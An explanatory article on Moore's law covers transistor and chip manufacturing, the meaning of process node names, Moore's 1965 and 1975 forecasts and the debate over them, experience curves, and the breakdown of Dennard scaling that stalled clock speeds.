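# Moore's law, the physical limits of smaller transistors, and the move to larger computing systems

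## Transistors, chips and process nodes

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds a circuit of transistors and the wiring between them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965, and chipmakers have used it as a benchmark ever since.

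Any two counts taken some years apart give a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a certain factor over t years, then

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 41% a year means a factor of 1.41 over one year. Since ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.41 is 0.344, the quantity doubles in two years. The formula works just as well over long spans. The journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), put the growth in transistors per chip since 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, at about 15-million-fold. Over 49 years that is a doubling every 2.06 years.

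### The transistor as a switch

Each transistor in a modern chip has a source, where current enters, and a drain, where it leaves. A short stretch of silicon called the channel connects them. A very thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate, so that the gate's voltage can act on the channel without any current passing between the two.

In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel. The channel then conducts, and the switch is on. Without that voltage, the channel holds too few mobile charges to carry much current, so the switch is off. A p-type transistor instead conducts when the gate voltage is low. Designers pair the two types so that one of them always blocks the path from the power supply to ground once the circuit has settled. This arrangement, called CMOS, draws little power except while it switches. Two transistors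 of each type make a NAND gate ("gate" here means a small logic circuit, not the terminal), whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Designers can build every other logical or arithmetic operation from NAND gates.

Some current, called leakage, always flows through a transistor even when it is off. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry target for one future generation of transistors. For each micrometre of channel width, the target is 587 microamperes when on and 0.1 nanoamperes when off. The on current is nearly six million times the off current, but a chip with a hundred billion transistors still has to supply the leakage from all of them.

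The gate length is the length of the channel, between source and drain, that the gate controls. Shorter gates used to make transistors switch faster, but a gate has less control over a very short channel, so chipmakers have changed the transistor's shape to restore that control. The older planar transistor has its gate on one side of a flat channel. In the FinFET, which Intel adopted in 2011, the channel stands up as a fin and the gate covers three sides. In the newest design, the gate surrounds thin, stacked silicon sheets. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest maker of chips designed by other companies, has mass-produced these nanosheet transistors since the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

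### From wafer to working chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in leading plants. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film, one patch at a time. A developer washes away either the part of the film that the light struck or the part that it missed. The factory can then etch away the bare areas, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or deposit metal or insulator. Then it strips the remaining film and starts on the next layer. It builds the transistors first, then the wiring above them. TSMC's "3 nm" process stacks 15 levels of metal, as Scotten Jones (2023) noted in *IEDM 2022*, an account of a conference on electronic devices.

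Making a layer takes about the same work whether it holds a million transistors or a trillion, so the cost of a wafer depends on how many steps it needs and how hard they are, and hardly at all on the number of transistors. Smaller transistors have usually been cheaper because more of them fit on a wafer.

Once the circuits are made, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each carrying one circuit. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, or about 65 of 800. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced pattern can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. A single flaw spoils one of the 640 small dies or one of the 65 large ones, so large dies have lower yields. For TSMC's "3 nm" process, Jones relayed reports of yields between 60% and 80%. At 60%, each working die costs a third more than at 80%. The factory then mounts the working dies in packages,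 the housings that connect them to external circuits.

Much of a processor's area is used for memory. SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, uses six transistors to store each bit. DRAM, the cheaper and slower main memory, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor connected to a single transistor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it periodically.

### Four quantities that get confused

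People use "Moore's law" to mean improvement in at least four different measures: transistors per chip, transistor density (transistors per square millimetre), cost per transistor, and computing performance. For decades all four improved together, but one can improve without the others.

A chip can have more transistors without being denser. Two Intel processors from 2008 both had 2.8 million transistors per square millimetre, but one had 230 million transistors on 83 square millimetres and the other had 731 million on 263. In 1998, by contrast, Intel moved the Pentium II to a finer process, which shrank the die from 195 to 113 square millimetres while the transistor count stayed at 7.5 million. Over the long run, most of the growth in transistor count has come from density. Samuel Moore estimated that the transistor's linear dimensions had shrunk about a thousandfold since 1971, which makes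 room for a million times as many in the same area. The remaining factor of 15 in the growth of the count must have come from larger dies and tighter layouts.

Transistor density depends on the type of circuit measured. SRAM is regular and dense, and logic is less so. In 2017 Mark Bohr, then at Intel, proposed counting the transistors in two common logic cells, weighting the cells by how often designs use each, and leaving out SRAM. TSMC quotes its density gains for a hypothetical chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuitry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. The choice of circuits can change the measured gain. From TSMC's "5 nm" process to N3E, the second version of its "3 nm" process, logic cells became 1.39 to 1.56 times as dense, according to Jones's figures, but SRAM cells did not shrink, as Dick James reported in *TSMC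 Reveals 3nm Process Details*.

Cost per transistor depends on density, yield and the price of a processed wafer. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), from the engineers' professional body IEEE, set targets for each new generation: at least 30% less area for the same circuit, a wafer at most 30% more expensive, and a die 15% cheaper. A die 30% smaller, on a wafer that costs 30% more, would cost 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 times the old price, a saving of only 9%. A generation therefore has to beat its area target or its wafer target to reach 15%. If the wafer cost 43% more, the same reduction in area would leave the cost per transistor unchanged.

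Performance, the useful work a chip completes in a second, is the measure least directly tied to the transistor count. It depends on how fast the transistors switch, how many can work at once without overheating the chip, and how quickly data reach them. In the same roadmap, IEEE forecast that the area of a given system would shrink by an average of 28% per generation between 2020 and 2034, while the clock, which sets the pace of a processor's steps, would slow from 3.1 GHz to 2.9 GHz. Designers can also improve performance without adding transistors, by arranging them better for the task. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), is a chip specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses.

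### What "3 nm" and "A14" mean

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name looks like a measurement and used to be one. According to Samuel Moore, through the 1970s and 1980s the gate length was nearly equal to half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next, so either could name the process. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which roughly halved the area per transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same space.

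Gate length and wire half-pitch diverged in the mid-1990s. Chipmakers shortened gates faster than anything else on the chip, so the "130 nm" process had 70 nm gates. EDACafe (2020), summarising the IEEE roadmap, describes how marketing pressure for a smaller number led companies to average the two dimensions, and how some later counted the gate alone. Then gates nearly stopped shrinking, but the numbers in process names kept falling. Intel's "22 nm" process of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a wire half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide, none of which matched the name.

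The sizes in process node names still shrink to about 0.7 times the previous one each generation, with some rounding: 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm and then A14. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 means 1.4 nm, but no part of the transistor has to be that size.

For its "3 nm" process, TSMC disclosed a contacted gate pitch of 45 nm, which is the distance from one gate to the same point on the next. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* called this the tightest pitch reported by any contract chipmaker and predicted 45 to 47 nm in real designs. The matching gate length is 16 nm, an industry target used in *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* (Kao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), not a measurement of TSMC's product. At that length, the gate is about five times as long as the name suggests, and insulating spacers and the metal contact take up the other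 29 nm of the pitch.

The mismatch between node names and physical dimensions grows with each generation. In *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026) at the Belgian research centre imec study a generation far beyond anything in production. Its name, A2, suggests 0.2 nm, but they plan for a gate length of 10 nm and a gate pitch of 36 nm.

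| Name of the process | Gate length | Gate length ÷ name | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "130 nm" | 70 nm | 0.5 | Samuel Moore |
| "22 nm" (Intel) | 26 nm | 1.2 | Samuel Moore |
| "3 nm" | 16 nm | 5 | roadmap target, Kao and colleagues |
| "2.1 nm" | 14 nm | 7 | roadmap target, Kao and colleagues |
| "A2" (0.2 nm) | 10 nm | 50 | research target, Xi and colleagues |

A node name does not mean the same thing at every company. Jones calculated that TSMC's densest logic cells at "5 nm" were 1.30 times as dense as Samsung's at "5 nm". In an editorial that TelecomTV republished as *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Intel's Bohr complained that some firms had moved to a new name with little or no gain in density. Intel had an interest in the matter because its "10 nm" was about as dense as its rivals' "7 nm", as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out.

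The labels do some harm by making the limit of shrinking seem closer than it is. One nanometre is barely the width of five silicon atoms, so a "1 nm" process sounds like the smallest possible, but the features that set the limit are tens of nanometres apart. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the IEEE roadmap, proposed replacing the name with three numbers: gate pitch, metal pitch and the number of tiers of transistors. Under this scheme, "5 nm" becomes G48M36T1. Under the old half-pitch rule, it would have been "18 nm".

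### Denser chips and larger systems

Engineers can use more transistors on a problem by making chips denser or by building larger systems. They can make a chip denser by shrinking the transistors and the wiring around them, or by building a second tier of transistors on top of the first. A larger system uses more silicon at the same density, with bigger dies, several dies in one package, many packages in a rack, and many racks in a data centre.

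Chipmakers are working both on denser chips and on ways to combine several dies. In 2022 Intel presented research on channel materials a few atoms thick, meant to fit more transistors onto a single chip, and on bonding small separate dies ("chiplets") together. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator of 2026 has 336 billion transistors, partly because it joins two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with two smaller ones for input and output.

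When a denser process goes well, each transistor costs less and uses less energy, so the same money and electricity provide more computing. Doubling a system's transistors by adding identical chips instead takes twice the silicon and about twice the power, and data has to move over longer distances between the chips.

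## Why Moore's law is a trend and not a law of nature

In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the early Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to write an article for its 35th anniversary. Integrated circuits were then so expensive that few customers outside the military and NASA bought them. Moore later recalled at a public event that he had wanted to persuade other customers that the circuits would become cheap (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005). His article is an argument about cost, and the doubling it is remembered for takes up one paragraph.

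### The cost curve of 1965

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. He counted resistors, capacitors and diodes as well as transistors. Adding a component to a simple circuit costs almost nothing, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But larger circuits have lower yields, and past a certain point the falling yield outweighs the saving. The cost per component therefore falls and then rises as the number of components per chip grows, forming a U-shaped curve.

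A simple model, which is not Moore's own, shows where the bottom of the U lies. Suppose that a chip costs C to make and package whatever it carries, that each component takes up an area a, and that flaws fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area. A chip with n components then works with probability e^(−Dan), so

cost per working component = C × e^(Dan) / n

The cost per component is lowest at n = 1/(Da), where a chip has one flaw on average and 37% of chips work. A manufacturer can raise this best number of components by shrinking them, which reduces a, or by making the process cleaner, which reduces D. Halving either one doubles the best number and halves the lowest cost. Fairchild was improving both, so the best number rose every year. It was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, according to Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000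 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack explained that a flaw takes up space and can destroy two adjacent transistors, so a pair is hardly more likely to fail than one. Yield becomes a serious problem only when the circuit is much larger than a typical flaw. Sceptics had reasoned that if only 20% of transistors work, a circuit of eight should work with probability 0.2^8, or once in 390,000 attempts, but this calculation assumes that neighbouring transistors fail independently.

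For his longer forecast, Moore used a different plot, with a line drawn through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The series began with a single transistor in 1959, and in 1965 Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components, which is six doublings in six years. Ten more yearly doublings would give 64 × 2^10 = 65,536 components by 1975, and Moore wrote 65,000. He also checked that these would fit on a chip. Existing methods could place 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 on a square inch, so 65,000 needed only about a quarter of a square inch.

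The two plots do not quite agree. Going from 10 components to 50 in three years means doubling every 15 or 16 months, and going from 50 to 1,000 in five years means doubling every 14 months, but the forecast for 1975 assumes doubling every 12 months. Tuomi traced the mismatch to Moore's switch from calculated cost curves to actual chips, which Moore treated as if each were the cheapest of its year.

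### Larger dies, finer lines and "cleverness"

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which was preparing a 16,384-bit memory chip with about 32,000 components. That was nine doublings from 64 components, one fewer than forecast. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) treated the annual doubling as roughly confirmed and asked where the growth had come from.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
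|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore measured the die areas and the line widths, which had shrunk from about 25 micrometres to 5. He attributed the remaining growth in components per chip, a factor of 100, to cleverness, meaning better layouts that gave less of the chip's surface to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components from one another. Tuomi objected that Moore had calculated with about 64,000 components when his newest chip had half as many. The lower count would reduce the factor from 100 to 50, a difference of one doubling out of 16.

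The new memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), convinced Moore that cleverer design had little left to contribute. A CCD passes packets of charge from one electrode to the next. Its memory array needs no contacts inside it, and the electrodes can sit as close together as the process allows, so it wastes hardly any area. Moore thought better layouts could raise the component count by at most another factor of four. He expected dies to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at the old pace, and concluded that by the end of the decade the component count might double every two years.

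Larger dies and finer lines had together given a factor of 640 in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore cautiously rounded this up to two years. In 2005, according to Microprocessor Report, he put the actual pace since his revision at about 21 months. He was partly lucky, because he had inferred the limit from a CCD memory chip, and CCD memories failed commercially when slight radioactivity in their packaging corrupted the stored data.

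### Where "18 months" came from

Many accounts give the doubling time as 18 months and attribute it to Moore, but Tuomi quotes him as saying "I never said 18 months". At the 2005 event, Dave House, a former Intel manager, explained that the company had found transistor counts of little use in selling processors. Its marketing instead promised that performance would double every 18 months, since transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous. People then applied House's figure to the transistor count. Moore, who was on stage with him, agreed with this account.

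Tuomi doubted House's account of the 18-month figure, because the figure was already common in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But his own data fit that account better than he acknowledged. Clock speeds rose about fourfold in the first decade of desktop computers, which is two doublings. Transistor counts that double every two years add five more, and seven doublings in ten years is one every 17 months. Still, 18 months was too optimistic as a description of real performance. The number of instructions that Intel's processors completed per second grew only about tenfold in their first ten years, a doubling every three years. That measure is crude, since a later processor could do more work with each instruction.

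Over decades, a few months' difference in the doubling time greatly changes the predicted number of components on a chip. Microprocessor Report (2004) started from 50 components in 1965 and calculated the number in 2004 for three doubling times. Doubling every 12 months gave 27.4 trillion, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium 4 then had 125 million transistors, which corresponds to doubling every 22 months, and its largest Itanium 2 had 592 million, which corresponds to doubling every 20 months.

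### Did people restate the law until it fitted?

In 2002, Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid and seemed to hold only because people kept changing its terms and choosing data that fit. In 1965, Moore wrote about the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975, he plotted the most complex chip that anyone could make, and a graph he published in 1979 showed most of Intel's recent chips at a tenth to a thousandth of that limit. Later writers measured transistors instead of components, then processor speed, and then the price of computing.

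The trend also depends on how chips are dated. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it first became available, or to about 1983, when shipments were high. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and about 54 months across the first Pentium families.

He was right that the doubling was irregular and that a claim about transistor counts is not a claim about speed or price. But the deviations largely cancel out. The first and last processors in the data he used had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, which gives a doubling every 24.5 months. The slow stretch of the 1990s ended when Intel moved blocks of fast memory onto the processor die and the count jumped. Density also grew exponentially for decades. Samuel Moore's estimate that linear dimensions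 shrank a thousandfold implies that density doubled about every two and a half years.

Tuomi's evidence on prices is weaker than he thought. He reported that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999 and converted this into a halving every 24 months, but at that rate a price halves in about 16 months. His wider point about uneven progress still holds, because prices fell by only 18% a year from 1976 to 1989 and took three and a half years to halve.

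In 1975 Moore predicted a slower rate and gave his reasons before the slowdown came, which counts against the charge that he adjusted the law after the fact. Logic chips then doubled at about that rate for some forty years, as Mack noted in IEEE Spectrum. The forecast was accurate as "roughly every two years, for the leading chips", but not in versions that give the doubling period to the exact month or cover every kind of chip.

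### What a law of physics would need

A forecast can come true for forty years without being a law of nature. In a physical law, nature fixes the size of the effect. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. The U-shaped cost curve explains why the best number of components rises when the process improves, but not why the process should improve by a factor of two every year or every two years. Moore read that rate off a graph. Microprocessor Report compared his law with Bode's law, an old observation that each planet lies roughly twice as far from the Sun as the one before. Astronomers do not expect other solar systems to follow the same pattern.

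A physical law also holds whenever its conditions are met, whereas Moore made a forecast for a limited period. He was confident about the short term, called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", and saw no reason for the rate to change within ten years. The rate did later change, and it also varied by product. According to IEEE Spectrum, memory chips doubled about every 18 months while logic chips took two years, mainly because memory is simpler to design.

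Above all, Moore's law depends on how much manufacturers spend, unlike a law of physics. No budget can make a signal travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Moore wrote that nothing fundamental stood in the way of perfect yields, and that "only the engineering effort is needed". Manufacturers would raise yields as far as was profitable. In the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit DRAM chip but needed about $400 million of new facilities to make it in quantity. Mass production was physically possible, but nobody in that market was earning money, so Intel gave up DRAM altogether, as Tuomi recounts. Fifty years after his article, Moore called his prediction an economic observation as much as a scientific one, according to Fortune (2015).

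If no law of nature fixed the rate, its steadiness needs another explanation. Researchers and people in the industry have offered several, which lead to different forecasts.

### A target that firms dared not miss

Mack called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Moore described how it worked. Each generation of technology made chips cheaper than the last, so a firm one generation behind had higher costs and slower products. He told the 2005 audience that chipmakers came to see that "unless they stay at least on that curve, they fall behind". Carver Mead, the physicist who coined the name "Moore's law", added that engineers worked the extra hours only because they believed the next step was possible.

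Competition explains why each firm hurried, but the firms also had to agree on a pace. A new generation needs lithography machines, light-sensitive films, materials and design software, mostly from different companies and all ready at about the same time. Chipmakers can't start until the tools are ready, and a toolmaker that finishes early has no customers. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, the forerunner of the IEEE roadmap, gave them common dates. A worldwide group of experts agreed on its contents, and the 2001 edition included projections to 2016.

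The target probably made progress steadier and better coordinated, but it cannot have started the trend, because the count had already doubled every year from 1959 to 1965, before there was a forecast to aim at. Moore said that he had not meant to set the industry a challenge and that much of the progress would have happened anyway. Tuomi denied that the law had driven the industry at all, and pointed out that the roadmap was inconsistent about it. The introduction to the 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, or a hundredfold increase in a decade, but the edition based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years, which is a tenfold increase. Engineers could still work to the roadmap's detailed dates and dimensions despite this inconsistency.

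If coordination set the pace, the trend should last as long as several firms compete at the leading edge and each expects the others to move on schedule. It could slow abruptly once a firm no longer fears that a rival will overtake it, or once its suppliers doubt that it will buy the next machine, because they would then have less reason to meet the roadmap's dates.

### Costs that fall with experience

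In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, B is a constant and w measures how fast the makers learn. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 29% if w is 0.5. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning, which is that a firm gains experience with every unit it makes and uses it to improve the technology. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild and later co-founder of Intel, offered chips for much less than they then cost to make, counting on a similar drop in cost.

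Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law against a generalised Moore's law, in which unit cost falls exponentially with time. They collected yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium and beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to a given year and compared its forecasts with the later data. They also tested a formula based on annual output, to represent economies of scale, and several variants and combinations.

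Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though it fell slightly further behind at long horizons. The difference between the two was of borderline statistical significance. Some technologies were harder to predict than others, and this mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the errors of the two laws were highly correlated.

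The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law are so hard to tell apart. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative output x grows as e^(gt), where t is time, then cost is proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured w closely matched m/g. Their data therefore cannot show whether experience or the passage of time lowered costs. Separating the two would require technologies whose output stopped growing exponentially, and the database had too few. The results do suggest that costs can fall exponentially without an industry target, since the cost of beer did so, though much more slowly, without a famous forecast to meet.

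Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of output changes. Suppose the cost of a chip component halves every two years while cumulative output doubles every year. If cumulative output began to double only every two years, Wright's law implies that the cost would take four years to halve, whereas Moore's law implies no change. If annual output stopped growing, each doubling of cumulative output would take twice as long as the one before, so under Wright's law costs would fall more and more slowly. A surge in demand would make them fall faster. Forecasting costs with Wright's law therefore requires a sales forecast.

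### More researchers for each doubling

A steady trend can also hide a rising effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If density kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each researcher's contribution to that growth fell to one eighteenth of what it had been. Over 45 years, the increase averages 6.6% a year, so the number of researchers doubled about every 11 years.

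Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the work, disputed the word "harder". It counted 25 doublings in density since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. The latest doubling added far more transistors per square millimetre than the first, so it is not surprising that it took more people. The commentary does not dispute the estimate, only the assumption that constant percentage growth is normal for a technology. On either reading, doubling at a constant pace took ever more people.

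Extrapolating Moore's law is riskier than the smooth curve suggests because it assumes that research effort will keep growing too. According to Bloom and colleagues' equation, a research workforce the size of that in the early 1970s would today produce one-eighteenth of the growth, so a doubling that takes two years would take 36. Research effort can outgrow the economy for a long time while the industry is small, but not indefinitely.

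The three explanations are compatible. Cheaper chips brought more sales, sales paid for more researchers, and the roadmap set out what they needed to have ready and when. None of the explanations is a fully reliable guide to the future, because each process can speed up or slow down.

### How far ahead one can extend the line

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without choosing an explanation for it, as long as they are honest about the error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years do not make up for a bad one. A forecast should therefore start from the latest value, not from the fitted line.

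In the simplest version, with independent shocks of variance K² and m years of past data, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the sum of the future shocks, and the second comes from estimating the drift from limited past data. With 50 years of data, the typical error is about 3.5 times one year's shock after ten years and 5.3 times after twenty. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. They tested their formula by making forecasts from past data, and it described the errors well across many technologies and forecast horizons. But the size of the shocks is estimated from past data, so the formula cannot be used to predict a physical limit the technology has not yet reached.

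## The end of faster clocks and the turn to parallel and specialised chips

Clock speeds had risen along with transistor counts for decades, but in the mid-2000s they almost stopped rising, even though transistor counts kept doubling. Chipmakers could still shrink transistors, but they could no longer lower the voltage to match, so faster clocks would have made the chips too hot.

### Dennard scaling

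In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor affects its speed and power. Their paper, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), deals with transistors about one micrometre in size. Under the rule named after Dennard, power per unit of area stays constant if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together.

Suppose that a new generation divides every length by 1.4, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, and divides the voltage by 1.4 as well. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so electrons cross the channel at the same speed as before. The other changes follow:

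1. The gate and the channel act as the two plates of a capacitor. Capacitance is proportional to the plates' area divided by the gap between them. The area falls by a factor of 1.96 and the gap by 1.4, so capacitance falls by 1.4.
2. The channel holds as much charge per unit of area as before, and the charge moves at the same speed, but the channel is narrower. The current falls by 1.4.
3. To switch the next transistor, a transistor has to move a charge equal to capacitance times voltage. That charge falls by 1.96 and the current by only 1.4, so the delay falls by 1.4 and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.

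Atienza, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management*, give the standard formula for the power that a circuit spends on switching:

switching power = a × f × C × V²

Here a is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, f is the clock frequency, C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. If C and V are each divided by 1.4 and f is multiplied by 1.4, the power per transistor falls by a factor of 1.96. The same area holds 1.96 times as many transistors, so the power per unit area stays the same.

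If the voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink, power density doubles with each generation. The electric field gets stronger, but electrons in a short channel already move close to their top speed, so the delay still falls by only a factor of about 1.4. The drop in capacitance and the rise in frequency offset each other, so each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor did, and twice as many fit in the same area.

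| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | unchanged |
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Delay | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Energy per switch (C × V²) | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Transistor density | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power density | unchanged | × 2 |

Chipmakers never followed the first column exactly. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues at Stanford, covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Processors ran at 5 volts until the 0.6-micrometre generation, because other logic chips used that voltage and heat was not yet a problem. They then moved to 3.3 volts, and down to the 130 nm generation the voltage fell only about as fast as the square root of the feature size. The higher voltage made the gates faster, but power density rose more than 32-fold from Intel's 80386 in 1985 to the processors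 of 2005.

Clock speeds had also risen faster than the transistors alone allowed. Clocks became about 200 times as fast from the 80386 to the Pentium 4. Much of this increase came from pipelining, in which a processor splits each instruction into short steps and works on several instructions at once. The 80386 had a two-stage pipeline, and the last Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that faster transistors alone would have brought clocks to only about 500 MHz by 2012. Designers had also let chips run hotter in exchange for speed for twenty years, and by 2005 the chips were about as hot as affordable cooling allowed. The familiar account, in which Dennard scaling held until about 2005 and then failed, is therefore too simple.

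### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage and switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the transistor therefore requires a lower threshold, which increases leakage.

When a transistor is off, an energy barrier separates the source from the channel. Heat gives the electrons in the source a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross. Their number is proportional to e^(−qV/kT), where V is the height of the barrier in volts, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts (mV), so to reduce the leakage tenfold, the barrier has to rise by

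(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 26 mV × 2.3 ≈ 60 mV

At room temperature, even a perfect gate needs 60 mV to raise the barrier enough to cut leakage tenfold, and a real gate needs more. The required voltage rises with temperature, to about 71 mV at 85 °C. Conversely, lowering the threshold voltage by 60 mV multiplies the leakage by ten.

Dennard scaling would divide the threshold voltage by 1.4 each generation, so a threshold of 300 mV would fall to 214 mV and then to 153 mV. The first step would multiply the leakage of each transistor by 27 and the second by another factor of 10, while the number of transistors in the same area would quadruple over the two generations. Smaller dimensions do not help, because neither the temperature nor the charge of an electron depends on the size of the transistor.

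The same 60 mV limits how low the supply voltage can go. Knobloch and colleagues cite the industry target of an on current nearly six million times the off current, or 6.8 factors of ten. At 60 mV per factor of ten, a perfect transistor would need about 0.4 volts to switch from off to on. In practice, designers choose a threshold voltage that keeps leakage acceptable. In an optimised processor, leakage power is around 30% of switching power, according to Danowitz and colleagues.

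The insulator under the gate reached its minimum thickness at about the same time. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives this minimum as about seven atoms, because current leaks through a thinner layer by quantum tunnelling. In 2007 chipmakers switched to insulators such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker for the same capacitance. This reduced leakage through the gate, but electrons could still cross the barrier in the channel, and supply voltages remained hard to reduce below about one volt.

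The industry foresaw these problems. A forum comment headed *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that Dennard's 1974 paper mentioned leakage below the threshold voltage as a limit, and that a 1995 guide to scaling, which Dennard co-wrote, had a subsection on the "Nonscalability of the Threshold Voltage". Engineers were much less sure whether someone would find a way around the limit.

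### What happened to speed and efficiency

Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation of clock speeds to about 2000, and Shape of Code to 2007. The fastest desktop processors have since stayed between about 4 and 6 GHz. If clock speeds had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years from 3.8 GHz in 2005, they would have reached about 110 GHz by 2025.

General-purpose processors still improved, but more slowly. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports that performance on a standard benchmark grew by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and by 22% a year after that. The time needed for a tenfold gain rose from five and a half years to nearly twelve.

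Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that since 2000 the number had doubled about every 2.6 years. This slowdown cuts the gain over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

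The table above helps explain both figures. If a generation takes two years, full Dennard scaling divides the energy per switch by 2.7 in that time, so efficiency doubles every 1.4 years. If the voltage stays fixed, efficiency doubles only about every four years. Koomey's revised figure lies between these two rates, which is consistent with a period when voltages still fell a little and designers found other ways to save energy.

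### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Each generation now gave designers more transistors but hardly any more power to run them. Using the extra transistors to build a larger processor was inefficient. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a processor's performance grows only with the square root of its complexity, so a design twice as complex is about 1.4 times as fast. Danowitz and colleagues found roughly this relationship in their data.

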